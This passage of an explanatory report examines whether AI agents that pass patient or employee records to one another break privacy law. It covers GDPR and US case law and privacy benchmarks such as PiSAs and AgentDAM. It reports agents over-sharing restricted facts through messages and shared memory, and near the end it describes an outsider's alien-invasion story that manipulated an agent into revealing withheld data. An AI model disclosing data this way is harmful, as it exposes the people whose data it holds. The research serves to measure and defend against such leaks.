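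None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply. The Council can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

If the proposal passes, a clinic that loses a list of names and appointment times might have to document the breach but not report it. The proposal would not make the clinic's over-shared message any more lawful, because it concerns when to report a breach and leaves the minimisation principle in place. But regulators would receive fewer reports of minor incidents, and such reports are one way they might discover that an organisation's agents have been passing whole records around.

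### What European courts compensate

A person can also enforce data-protection law by suing for compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR gives that right to anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage because of an infringement. The EU Court of Justice gave its first major interpretation of Article 82 in May 2023, in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21).

Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. The algorithm linked the claimant to a particular party without his consent. He was offended and claimed €1,000 for the upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure the inference caused him. His case resembles the clinic's because the postal service never passed the inference to a third party.

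The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also show actual damage and a causal link between the two. But the Court also held that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. It did not rule out that upset over purely internal processing could count as damage, so the ruling only partly supports the narrow view.

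The Court was stricter about fear of future misuse in *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), where an electronics store gave a customer's documents to the wrong person. The documents contained the customer's name, address, employer, income and bank details, but staff recovered them within about half an hour, and nothing suggested that the recipient had read them. The facts resemble Macnish's diary example, and the Court's refusal to compensate a hypothetical risk fits Macnish's account.

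Later rulings have given more weight to loss of control. In *PS GbR* (C-590/22), from June 2024, tax advisers had sent clients' tax documents to an old address, and nobody could establish whether the new residents had read them. The Court held that fear of disclosure can be enough for compensation, without proof of disclosure, if the claimants prove the fear and its negative consequences. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (C-200/23), from October 2024, Bulgaria's company register had put a woman's personal data online. The Court held that even a temporary loss of control can be damage, without any further tangible consequence. She still had to prove that she had suffered damage, however slight.

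Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this approach in November 2024 to people whose data strangers had scraped from Facebook. It held that loss of control was itself damage, even without misuse or a specific fear, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), decided in September 2025, a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The EU Court accepted that claimants can be compensated for negative feelings such as annoyance or worry if they prove those feelings and show that the infringement caused them.

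These rulings move the law only part of the way towards the control account. In each of the cases on loss of control, the data had gone to someone outside the organisation or had at least become available to outsiders, and none concerned two programs belonging to the same controller. A patient who learned of the clinic's message and proved that it caused her real distress could cite *Österreichische Post*, since the Court set no minimum level of seriousness. The clinic would cite *MediaMarktSaturn* and say that her fear of exposure was hypothetical, and it would probably win if it could show that nobody had opened the record.

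### Standing in American courts

A US federal court can hear a claim only if the claimant has standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied that requirement to inaccurate internal files in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It used only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

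A jury found that TransUnion had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act in its treatment of the 8,185 class members and awarded them more than $60 million in total. The company had sent the reports of 1,853 members to businesses during the period at issue, but the other 6,332 files had stayed in its own systems. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that those 6,332 people lacked standing to claim damages over the inaccurate alerts. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

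The claimants argued that TransUnion had published the files internally by giving them to its employees and to the firms that printed its letters. The majority replied in a footnote that American defamation law had not traditionally treated sharing within a company as publication, and that courts had generally required proof that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". This requirement is close to Posner's argument, and it would be a serious obstacle for a patient suing over a message between two programs.

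*Hunstein v. Preferred Collection & Management Services* (2022) extended the reasoning to a company's contractor. A debt collector had sent a mailing firm details of a man's debt for his young son's medical treatment, and the firm's system put them into a standard letter. The man sued, arguing that this violated a federal ban on telling third parties about debts. The full federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama dismissed the case for lack of standing. It compared his complaint to the traditional wrong of publicising private facts and found that nothing had become public. The dissenting judges thought the injury was close enough in kind to that wrong and that the majority had demanded too exact a match.

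The result can change when strangers obtain data. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), criminals stole a former employee's social security number, bank details and other information and published them on the dark web. A different federal appeals court held that she had standing, even though nobody had yet used the data to defraud her. The risk of fraud was no longer speculative, because known criminals already had the information.

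### Broken rules without a claim

These cases show that breaking a rule, suffering damage and being able to sue are separate things, which the word "breach" tends to obscure. In *TransUnion*, a jury found that the company had broken the law, but 6,332 of the people affected could not pursue their claim in federal court. The claimant in *Österreichische Post* could bring his case, but still had to prove that the infringement had damaged him. EU courts generally consider damage as part of the case, while American federal courts decide whether there is a concrete injury before considering the merits.

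Quebec's courts have also distinguished between an incident and compensable damage. In 2022 the province's Court of Appeal rejected a class action over a lost, unencrypted laptop that held information about roughly 50,000 investors. The loss was serious enough for the organisation to warn the investors, but the court held that ordinary worry and the inconvenience of checking their accounts did not justify compensation.

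Such judgments do not establish that internal over-sharing is harmless or lawful. The Supreme Court decided only that people whose TransUnion files had stayed inside the company could not claim damages over them in federal court, not that the files were acceptable. HIPAA leaves enforcement mainly to HHS and gives patients no right to sue under it, even if their records are stolen. If having no private claim meant that nothing was wrong, even the theft of medical records would not be a wrong under HIPAA.

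The GDPR's scale of fines is further evidence against the strongest form of the narrow view. Failure to notify a breach can cost an organisation up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as the EDPB guidelines note. Under Article 83(5), the maximum for violating the basic principles in Article 5, including data minimisation, is twice as high. A regulator would be unlikely to impose a fine near either maximum for one message between two agents, but the legislators evidently considered violations of minimisation serious even without unauthorised access.

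## Who counts as an outsider when agents share data

The clinic's message is a fairly easy case because both agents belong to the clinic and nobody outside it reads the record. Outsiders are harder to identify when two agents run on the same server but act for different people, or when they belong to two companies that have a contract with each other. Someone who holds the strict legal view can condemn an unnecessary message without deciding who is inside the system, but anyone who thinks that only unauthorised access is a breach must first decide who was authorised.

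### Five arrangements

Under Article 4(9) of the GDPR, a recipient is any person or body that receives personal data, "whether a third party or not". Article 4(10) defines a third party as anyone other than the person the data are about, the controller, the processor, and people authorised to process the data under the direct authority of the controller or processor. Applying these definitions to an agent means identifying the person or organisation that receives the data through it.

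| Arrangement | Who can read the data | For whom the receiving agent acts | The recipient in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with several agents | That user, and any company that hosts the agents | The same user | Nobody new, unless another company hosts an agent |
| Several users of one shared system | Potentially every user | Whichever user is asking | Authorised staff are not third parties, but other users may be |
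| Agents of different departments | Staff of the receiving department | The department, within the same organisation | Authorised staff of the same controller, who are not third parties |
| An outside vendor acting as processor | The clinic and some of the vendor's staff | The clinic | A recipient but not a third party |
| Agents owned by different organisations | Staff of the other organisation | The other organisation | A recipient and a third party, usually a controller itself |

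If one receptionist uses both the scheduling agent and the verification agent, and is allowed to open the patient's record, a message between the agents doesn't reveal the record to anyone new. It makes most sense to call the agents trusted in this arrangement. The message may still have been unnecessary, but it hasn't crossed a trust boundary.

Suppose instead that the clinic's receptionists, nurses and doctors all use one assistant with a shared memory. A nurse tells it about a patient's psychiatric treatment. A receptionist later asks it when the patient is next due, and it mentions the treatment in its answer. The data have reached someone who should not have them, although they never left the clinic's system. The receptionist may also be a third party in law, since Article 4(10) exempts staff only if they are authorised to process the data. If patients also use the assistant to book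 appointments, each patient is clearly a third party in relation to every other patient's record.

Boundaries between departments can matter just as much. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for a manager, human resources and finance planning layoffs together. The human-resources agent knows that one employee is on protected leave and must not tell the other two agents. All three agents work for the same employer, so a message about the leave would not go to a third party if the staff receiving it were authorised, but it could affect who loses their job.

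YS and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind, in which agents could post to the whole group or send direct messages. Each agent had rules about what it could share and through which channel. GPT-4o's rate of serious privacy violations fell from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent when it was prompted to track what the other agents knew. GPT-5, the best of the six models, scored only 62 out of 100 on a combined measure of privacy, useful sharing, asking the right colleague and speed. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The scenarios are more useful as examples of how an agent can send a fact to the wrong colleague without any data leaving the employer.

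*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), classifies systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no authority over them all. Agents of separate business units within one company can fall into the second category. In mid-2026, the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents across departments on purpose. Agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents and calendars, so a company may have this arrangement without planning it.

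A software company that the clinic pays to run the verification agent is not fully an outsider if it handles the data only on the clinic's instructions. In that case it is a processor. Reid and colleagues similarly treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent as joint deployers of one agent. But a vendor that uses the records for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use under Article 28 of the GDPR. Reid and colleagues found that an agent in a customer-service system often passes on the entire original context when it hands a query to a specialist agent. A vendor that runs the specialist agent would then receive all of that context.

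An insurer's agent is a clearer case, because it acts for the insurer, whose interests may conflict with the patient's. The clinic may have good reason to tell the insurer about an appointment but no reason to send a history of diagnoses. If the clinic's agent sends the history anyway, the clinic has over-shared and also disclosed data to a third party without authority. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot unilaterally recall data it has sent to another and must rely on cooperation, contracts or the law, all of which are slower than agents. The clinic could delete its own copies within an hour, but not the insurer's. It also can't see the insurer's logs or how the insurer has set up its agent.

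Organisations can sometimes cooperate without exchanging the underlying records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

A system can move from one arrangement to another without its operator noticing. The clinic may have built its booking assistant to talk to patients, but a patient can send their own agent to make the booking. Reid and colleagues warn that the system then includes an agent the organisation doesn't govern. If the clinic still treats every participant as either its own software or the patient in person, it will misjudge who can read the conversation.

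### Data that identify nobody to the recipient

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it also matters whether the recipient can tell whom the data are about. An operator might replace patients' names with codes before its agents pass on records. This is called pseudonymisation, and a separate key still links the codes to the names.

The EU Court of Justice considered data of this kind in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and transferred its shares to a buyer. The next year the SRB invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They proved their identity, then submitted comments through an online form that gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the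 SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte for analysis. Only the SRB could link the codes to the people who wrote the comments.

Some of the people who had written comments complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed and reprimanded the SRB. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data once they reached Deloitte, because Deloitte could not identify anyone from them. The EU's lower court, the General Court, annulled the Supervisor's decision, and the Supervisor appealed.

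The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the authors by other means, such as checking the comments against other information. The Court added that the data would be personal again in any later transfer to someone who could reasonably identify the authors.

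This did not excuse the SRB from telling people about Deloitte. According to the Court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, so it depends on whether the controller can identify them. The Court therefore set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back to it.

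According to a case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, the judgment confirms a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, notes that the Court had not previously addressed the issue in these terms. The judgment concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but under that regulation's preamble, provisions that follow the same principles as the GDPR should be interpreted in the same way.

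Using codes would therefore change little about the clinic's original message. The clinic holds the key and runs both agents, so the record is personal data throughout, and sending an irrelevant diagnosis is still a minimisation violation. If a vendor without the key runs the verification agent, the record may not be personal data for the vendor, but it remains so for the clinic, which still has to justify sending it.

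Over-sharing can also undo the pseudonymisation. The vendor could hardly ever identify a patient from a code and two preferred times, but it might if the code came with a full medical history, including dates of treatment and perhaps a rare diagnosis. The Court's test takes account of the cost and time needed for identification and the technology available. An agent that can search the web and compare records in minutes reduces both the cost and the time, so a recipient that uses such agents may find it harder to argue that it cannot identify anyone from the data.

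### Two labels for every fact

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep data from the wrong users when a team shares one system. The study first appeared in July 2026, and a later revision tests newer models. Its 265 invented scenarios cover nine workplace tasks, including scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets and deciding whether a patient can leave hospital. One user has to make a decision, and colleagues hold the relevant facts. Nobody is trying to steal data, and every task can be solved without inappropriate disclosure.

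Gupta and colleagues gave each fact two labels. The appropriateness label records whether the system should use the fact for the task. In one hospital scenario, the physician reports that the patient is unstable. Under the hospital's rules, that fact alone is enough to decide that the patient must stay, so it is the only appropriate one. The visibility label records which users are allowed to know the fact, either because of their role or because they took part in an earlier conversation about it.

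Although Gupta and colleagues base both labels on contextual integrity, the appropriateness label works much like data minimisation. They mark a fact as appropriate if the correct decision depends on it, and everything else as inappropriate. The visibility label is closer to a test of unauthorised access. A violation occurs whenever a fact reaches the agent or memory of a user who should not have it, even if the task requires it.

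A system can therefore fail on one label and pass on the other. Suppose a manager is arranging a meeting and a colleague is unavailable from 10 to 11 because of an oncology appointment. If the manager already knows about the appointment, an agent that repeats the reason to the manager violates appropriateness but not visibility. If the agent tells a third employee who has no right to see the colleague's diary only that the colleague is unavailable, it violates visibility, even though arranging the meeting requires that information.

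A visibility violation is not necessarily a confidentiality breach in law. The data has reached a user's agent, but the user may never see it, and a breach under the GDPR also requires a security failure.

Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with those on appropriateness for 86.5 per cent of 599 facts. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the reviewers accepted a fact that was labelled inappropriate, so the benchmark probably counts some disclosures as violations that many people would consider reasonable. They agreed with the visibility labels in 80.6 per cent of cases. Under those labels, the person making the decision may always see every fact. The reviewers sometimes thought that person should not, so the benchmark may also miss some access violations.

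### How three designs compared

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of organising the agents. In the single-agent design, one agent serves everyone and holds all the information. In the centralised design, each user has an agent that holds only that user's information, and all messages go through a coordinator. The decentralised design divides the information the same way, but the agents message one another directly. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, under a strict instruction to share the absolute minimum.

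The table averages the results for the eight models.

| Design | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Restricted facts that reached a wrong user | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% by construction | 96.0% |
| Centralised | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| Decentralised | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% |

Gupta and colleagues assumed the 100 per cent for the single agent, rather than observing it, because every user talks to an agent that holds everyone's information. The figure fairly describes the risk, but it does not mean that every user saw every secret.

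For the other percentages, Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as disclosed if it appeared in any run. The average for one run is lower, at 29.3 per cent of inappropriate facts for the single agent, 17.7 for the centralised design and 12.0 for the decentralised one. Counting across runs makes sense for an organisation that will use a system many times, but the lower figures better describe a single request.

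Dividing the information among agents reduced inappropriate disclosure, partly because the agents shared less of everything. The decentralised agents gathered little more than half of the facts they needed. Although they disclosed fewer inappropriate facts, they were no better than the centralised agents at keeping restricted facts from the wrong users.

Between 79.6 and 100 per cent of runs failed, depending on the design and the model. A run failed if it contained a single violation of either kind or missed a single fact the task required. This is a demanding standard because a typical scenario has about 20 facts, and the single agent failed every time by construction. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rate, in the decentralised design, but reached the correct decision in only 41.9 per cent of those runs. Claude Fable 5.1 failed more often, in 87.0 per cent of runs, but decided correctly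 in 71.1 per cent, so a buyer who compared only failure rates would choose the system that made fewer correct decisions.

Results for individual tasks show more clearly that the two labels measure different things. When decentralised agents running Claude Sonnet 5 assigned software tickets, they disclosed only 8.8 per cent of the inappropriate facts, but 55.5 per cent of the restricted facts reached someone who should not have had them. Most facts in these scenarios are necessary for the task, so the agents had a reason to share them but sent them to the wrong people. Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern when it classified the severity of security incidents, disclosing 25.7 per cent of the inappropriate facts while only 1.2 per cent of the restricted ones reached a wrong user.

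A filter that removed everything the task didn't need would not have prevented most of the ticket system's access violations. In the incident system, the people who received surplus facts were mostly allowed to have them, so stricter access rules would have done little to reduce the surplus.

The hospital task is closest to the clinic's case. In the decentralised design, seven of the eight models disclosed between 3.2 and 11.7 per cent of the inappropriate facts, and no more than 4 per cent of the restricted facts reached a wrong user. Agents can evidently do much better than the overall averages suggest, although the patients were invented and the colleagues were cooperative. The study also tests each task separately, so it can't show whether an agent would bring up a patient's details in a later, unrelated job.

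### Facts that look relevant

The agents rarely disclosed personal facts unrelated to the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, the disclosure rate was 0.2 per cent for these facts, 35.7 per cent for private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for someone's absence, and 42.9 per cent for distractors, which seem relevant to the decision but should not affect it. The three types rank in the same order when averaged across all the models and designs.

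This suggests that a clinic's agent is unlikely to pick out an old, plainly irrelevant diagnosis to mention. If one appears in a message, it more likely came from software that forwards the whole record than from the model's judgement. The model's own mistakes are more likely to involve details that seem useful, such as why a patient can't come on Monday. People also disagree about whether the task needs those details.

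### Violations that move into memory

Gupta and colleagues also gave agents "hybrid" memory, in which each agent has a private store and all of them can read a shared one. They tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 36 scenarios, using three levels of privacy instruction.

With memory, agents in the decentralised design gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the facts they needed. Under the strictest instruction, they also sent about three messages per run instead of nearly 14, and the share of inappropriate facts in those messages fell from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent. Someone who monitored only the messages would conclude that privacy had improved.

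But the share of restricted facts that became available to a wrong user rose from between 14.9 and 28.0 per cent without memory, depending on the instruction, to between 35.6 and 50.0 per cent with hybrid memory. The agents had stopped asking one another for information and were reading it from the shared store, where every other user's agent could read it too. El Yagoubi and colleagues had already found more over-sharing between agents than in final outputs, and here some of that over-sharing had moved from messages into memory.

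Even under the strictest instruction, to write only what every team member was authorised to see, agents put 35.4 per cent of the restricted facts in the shared store. Reid and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train language models to deal with one user at a time, so the models can't reliably keep several people's information apart in one context.

In a larger test of the decentralised design, the rate of visibility violations was 13.4 per cent with no memory, the same with private memory alone, and 34.4 per cent with shared memory alone. But agents with shared memory gathered 68.2 per cent of the facts they needed, compared with 47.1 per cent for agents with only private memory. An operator that wants the benefits of shared memory would need to control who can read each entry, because telling the agents to be careful was not enough.

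### What the remedies cost

Gupta and colleagues tested three specialised privacy tools. PrivacyAlign, a small model trained to respect privacy norms, did worse than the general models when it worked as a single agent. It disclosed 76.2 per cent of the inappropriate facts and gathered only 75.1 per cent of the needed ones. The other two tools, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, filter what another model writes. With either filter, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed about 6 per cent of the inappropriate facts, compared with 24.8 per cent in the main test, which used no filter. The share of needed facts it gathered fell from 97.0 per cent to 74.6 per cent with Privasis and to 77.9 per cent with PrivacyChecker.

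The comparison probably overstates the filters' benefit, because the tests with filters used a smaller sample of scenarios. On a 36-scenario sample, the same model under the same strict instruction disclosed 6.5 per cent of the inappropriate facts without any filter, and gathered 81.4 per cent of the needed ones. If the samples are comparable, the filters prevented almost no disclosures beyond those the instruction had already prevented, and still lost some useful information. PrivacyChecker helped a little more when the model had no privacy instruction, reducing the disclosure rate from 20.0 to 16.1 per cent with no loss of needed facts.

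In the ticket task, Gupta and colleagues had more success with a simpler change, pairing each fact with a version that left out the private detail. For example, "has an oncology appointment from 10 to 11" came with "is unavailable from 10 to 11". Marking private details as sensitive had barely reduced inappropriate disclosure (from 18.0 to 16.5 per cent), but with the paired versions it fell to 4.9 per cent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 26.7 to 42.7 per cent. However, whoever writes the second version has to know in advance what the task needs.

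## What a task needs, and what is lost by sharing less

Judging whether the clinic's message shared too much requires first deciding what the verification agent needed. People who agree that agents should share only what a task requires can still disagree about who should decide what it requires.

### Who sets the standard

The easiest standard to check is a list that someone fixes in advance, as El Yagoubi and colleagues did for their benchmark. A clinic manager could decide that booking messages may contain a name, preferred times and the type of appointment, and a simple program could check every message against that list. But a list covers only the needs its author thought of. The booking agent has to know if a patient can't climb stairs, and a manager who didn't think of this will have left mobility off the list.

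People may also find it harder to agree on what a message should contain than on what it should leave out. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 people online to read pairs of messages that agents had written from private material, and to mark whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something relevant. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks for 78.4 per cent of messages and about omissions for 75.8 per cent. The agreement about omissions is only slightly above chance, because annotators marked an omission in just 16.5 per cent of messages, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72 per cent of the time. The annotators saw only the two messages, not the emails and files behind them, so people who knew the whole case might agree more often.

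Under the GDPR, the controller's purpose determines what data is necessary. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, object that companies choose purposes as broad as "improving services". Like Frischmann and Schneier, they prefer to judge necessity by the task the user has authorised (Frischmann is an author of both works). By that standard, a clinic could not use a patient's record to improve its services when she had asked only for an appointment.

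Users make requests in ordinary language, without listing the data the task requires. Kochar and colleagues call this the "semantic boundary problem". Suppose a patient writes, "Book my usual follow-up and make sure my insurance covers it." The agent has to look in her record to find out which follow-up is usual. It may need the diagnosis to choose the right specialist, and the insurer may want a treatment code that reveals the diagnosis. She authorised the task, but she probably never considered whether the insurer would learn why she was coming. It is also hard to limit the agent's permissions beforehand, because nobody knows exactly which data it will need until it starts looking.

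Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show that agents can respect users' preferences, but the prototypes mostly avoid the problem of deciding what a task needs. In one of them, a patient asks what a blood-pressure reading means and whether to change her medication. Her settings keep the conversation out of an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug-advertising platform, and she gets the same answer as she would without them. Advertising is clearly not part of her request, but it is much harder to say which of her medical records the answer requires, and the settings don't address that. The user's task is therefore a good standard for ruling out unrelated uses of data, but it helps less in deciding what to cut from a message between two agents that are both working on the task.

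The remaining option is to let the model decide as it works. A model can pass on a patient's mention of stairs even though nobody planned for it. But an auditor then has no fixed limit to compare the message with, and the model that might over-share also decides what counts as too much.

### A needed fact with a private detail attached

All four standards are hard to apply when a single entry contains both information the task needs and information it doesn't, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of an employee's oncology appointment from 10 to 11. If the allowed set treats the calendar entry as one field, an agent arranging a meeting must either withhold the entry and risk scheduling the meeting for 10.30, or share it and reveal the cancer treatment to the employee's colleagues.

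The shorter version, "unavailable from 10 to 11", avoids both. But unless someone has supplied it in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did, the agent has to write it instead of choosing among existing fields.

What the shorter version should contain depends on how the recipient will use it. If the organiser can ask people to rearrange their commitments, the agent should add that this one is fixed. If the hospital is across town, the agent may need to include travel time and say that the employee is unavailable from 9.15 to 11.45. Neither addition requires the agent to give the reason. But if the meeting is with an occupational-health adviser about time off for treatment, the adviser needs to know the reason.

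*PrivacyFlow* recommends that in such cases an agent first try to omit the information, then make it more general, then mask part of it, and finally ask the user. Omitting the calendar entry would cause a clash, so the agent would use the more general "unavailable". Masking would be worse here, because an entry that reads "appointment at [removed]" would show colleagues that there is something to hide.

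General wording can still reveal too much to a recipient who has related information. In one of the *PrivacyFlow* tests, an agent sent the phrase "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money and could compare the phrase with the patient's clinical records. The design also often failed to find the least revealing version. In half of the 200 failures its developers examined, the plan included more revealing content than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a ZIP code.

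### Testing whether agents can tell the difference

Two benchmarks test whether a single agent can tell which information a task needs. Neither covers messages between agents, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model that includes irrelevant private facts in a public post to include fewer when it briefs another agent.

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. For each task, annotators wrote an instruction, an outline of a situation and a list of private facts irrelevant to the task. A language model turned the outline into a realistic chat, email or set of notes that included the private facts. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. It only needed to approve the change,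 but it also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. GPT-4o checked everything the agents typed and counted a leak if any fact on the list appeared.

Without special instructions, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in about 10 per cent of tasks, the lowest rate, and one based on GPT-4o mini leaked data in 46 per cent, the highest. Leaks were most common when agents had to write at length. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

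Zharmagambetov and colleagues then told the agents to use as little data as possible and showed them worked examples. This cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 36.2 to 8.5 per cent. But much of the improvement came from forum posts, and at least one of the worked examples was a forum post. Of the other 150 tasks, at least one model leaked data in 73 before the change and still did in 55 after it. The instructions may have taught the models more about how to write forum posts than about how to judge what data a task needs.

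The study also asked the models directly whether they could share the private facts, and concluded that their answers greatly overstate how well they protect privacy in practice. This comparison seems wrong, because the paper gives the agents' task-success rates where their privacy scores should be. With the privacy scores from the main results, the conclusion still holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5 per cent when asked and 63.8 per cent when it acted. The gap almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and both Llama models scored higher when they acted than when asked. A model's answers about what it should share are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will share, and can either overstate or understate how well it protects privacy.

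All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models have been tested on different benchmarks, so their results are not directly comparable. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, even the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked in about a third of tasks. The benchmark's instructions deliberately encouraged agents to include too much, for example by asking for a briefing that made sense on its own. The agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1 per cent of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent, so they seem to recognise data that look sensitive better than data that are merely unnecessary. The *PrivacyFlow* tests were less demanding. Without protection, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 10.5 per cent of steps and the older Kimi K2 in 31.9 per cent. Newer models still overshare, although these tests can't show how much they have improved since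 2025.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on cases where the needed and sensitive facts were more closely related. In each of 125 cases, an agent searched sources such as emails, chats and meeting notes, then wrote to someone inside or outside the company. A case normally contained four entries the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation. Human reviewers agreed with these labels in 82.5 to 95 per cent of cases.

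This design measures both kinds of mistake. Nine models disclosed at least one sensitive entry in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53.1 per cent of the entries that recipients needed. Models that passed on more of the needed entries also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones, but the correlation was only about 0.4, and some models managed the trade-off much better than others. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 both passed on about 95 per cent of what recipients needed, but Grok-3 disclosed something sensitive about twice as often.

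When a user listed the sources to consult without checking them for sensitive material, GPT-5 disclosed sensitive material nearly twice as often and passed on less of what the recipient needed. The models tested are now old.

Fu and colleagues made each entry either needed or sensitive, though the simulated documents could mix the two. The private facts in AgentDAM were irrelevant to the task by design. Neither benchmark therefore tests the oncology case, in which the agent has to separate the needed and sensitive parts of a single entry.

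### The argument for full context

Engineers have a serious argument against limiting what agents tell each other. In the 2025 essay that recommended sharing full traces, Yan added a second principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Even if both subagents in the Flappy Bird example have read the whole conversation, they may produce a bird and a background in different visual styles because neither can see the other's choices. Yan advised developers to rule out by default any design that breaks these principles, and considered a single agent the simplest way to follow them.

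The same thing could happen in a clinic if one agent booked a specialist at the north building for 10 o'clock and another booked an interpreter at the south building. Each agent would have completed its own task, but the patient couldn't talk to the specialist.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly also blames failures on agents that don't share the same information about what has happened and what they have decided. Citing an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, it attributes 36 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents. Misalignment is a broad category, though, so the figure doesn't show how many of those failures more sharing would have prevented.

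In the 2026 essay, Yan still advised letting only one agent make changes while the others contributed advice or reviews. He reported that agents managing other agents wrongly assumed that the others had the same information. But he also reported that Cognition's isolated code reviewer found an average of two bugs in each set of changes written by its coding agent, about 58 per cent of them severe. He attributed the benefit of isolation partly to "context rot", the tendency of models to make worse decisions as their context grows. He said it was still an open problem how to pass context on "without drowning the receiver".

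Yan's second principle concerns decisions, and agents can often share a decision without sharing the personal data behind it. The clinic's two agents would have avoided their mistake if each had told the other the time and the building, and neither needed the diagnosis to do that. The first principle is harder to reconcile with sharing less, because an agent that doesn't know the patient has trouble with stairs can't know to ask about them. A system that shares less therefore needs a way to notice when information is missing and get it.

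### Ways to share less

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, put a separate filter in front of the agent that does the work. They wanted to stop outsiders from tricking a personal assistant into revealing its user's data. Their design works as follows:

1. The user states the task before the assistant has any contact with the outsider.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task and the user's data, and decides field by field which data are appropriate to share.
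3. The working agent receives only those fields and talks to the outsider.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the system can refer the request to the user, who may approve it.

The order matters because it prevents the outsider from influencing the minimiser. In one test, an ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94 per cent of the data it was meant to withhold. This fell to 45 per cent when the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the agent answered. An agent with a separate minimiser protected 97 per cent when the outsider made the same claim, and Bagdasarian and colleagues report only a small loss in usefulness.

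The tests used invented users with 26 neatly separated fields, and outsiders asked one question at a time. Real medical records contain a lot of free text, and a minimiser that selects whole fields would not turn an oncology appointment into "unavailable". In the clinic, the minimiser would sit between the scheduling agent and the verification agent and would have to read the whole record. The verification agent would receive less, but the clinic would add another program that processes everything. As the *GapLeak* results showed, the clinic would also have to block other routes to the record.

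An operator can also fix the format of the messages. Kochar and colleagues describe "firewall" designs that make outgoing data more abstract and force incoming messages into a structure suited to the task. The clinic's scheduling agent could fill in a form with boxes for a name, a date and a time, and the verification agent could answer yes or no. An ordinary program can enforce this without having to recognize medical information, because the form has no box for a diagnosis. But the form also has no box for information about stairs, and if the clinic adds a box for notes, the scheduling agent can put the diagnosis there.

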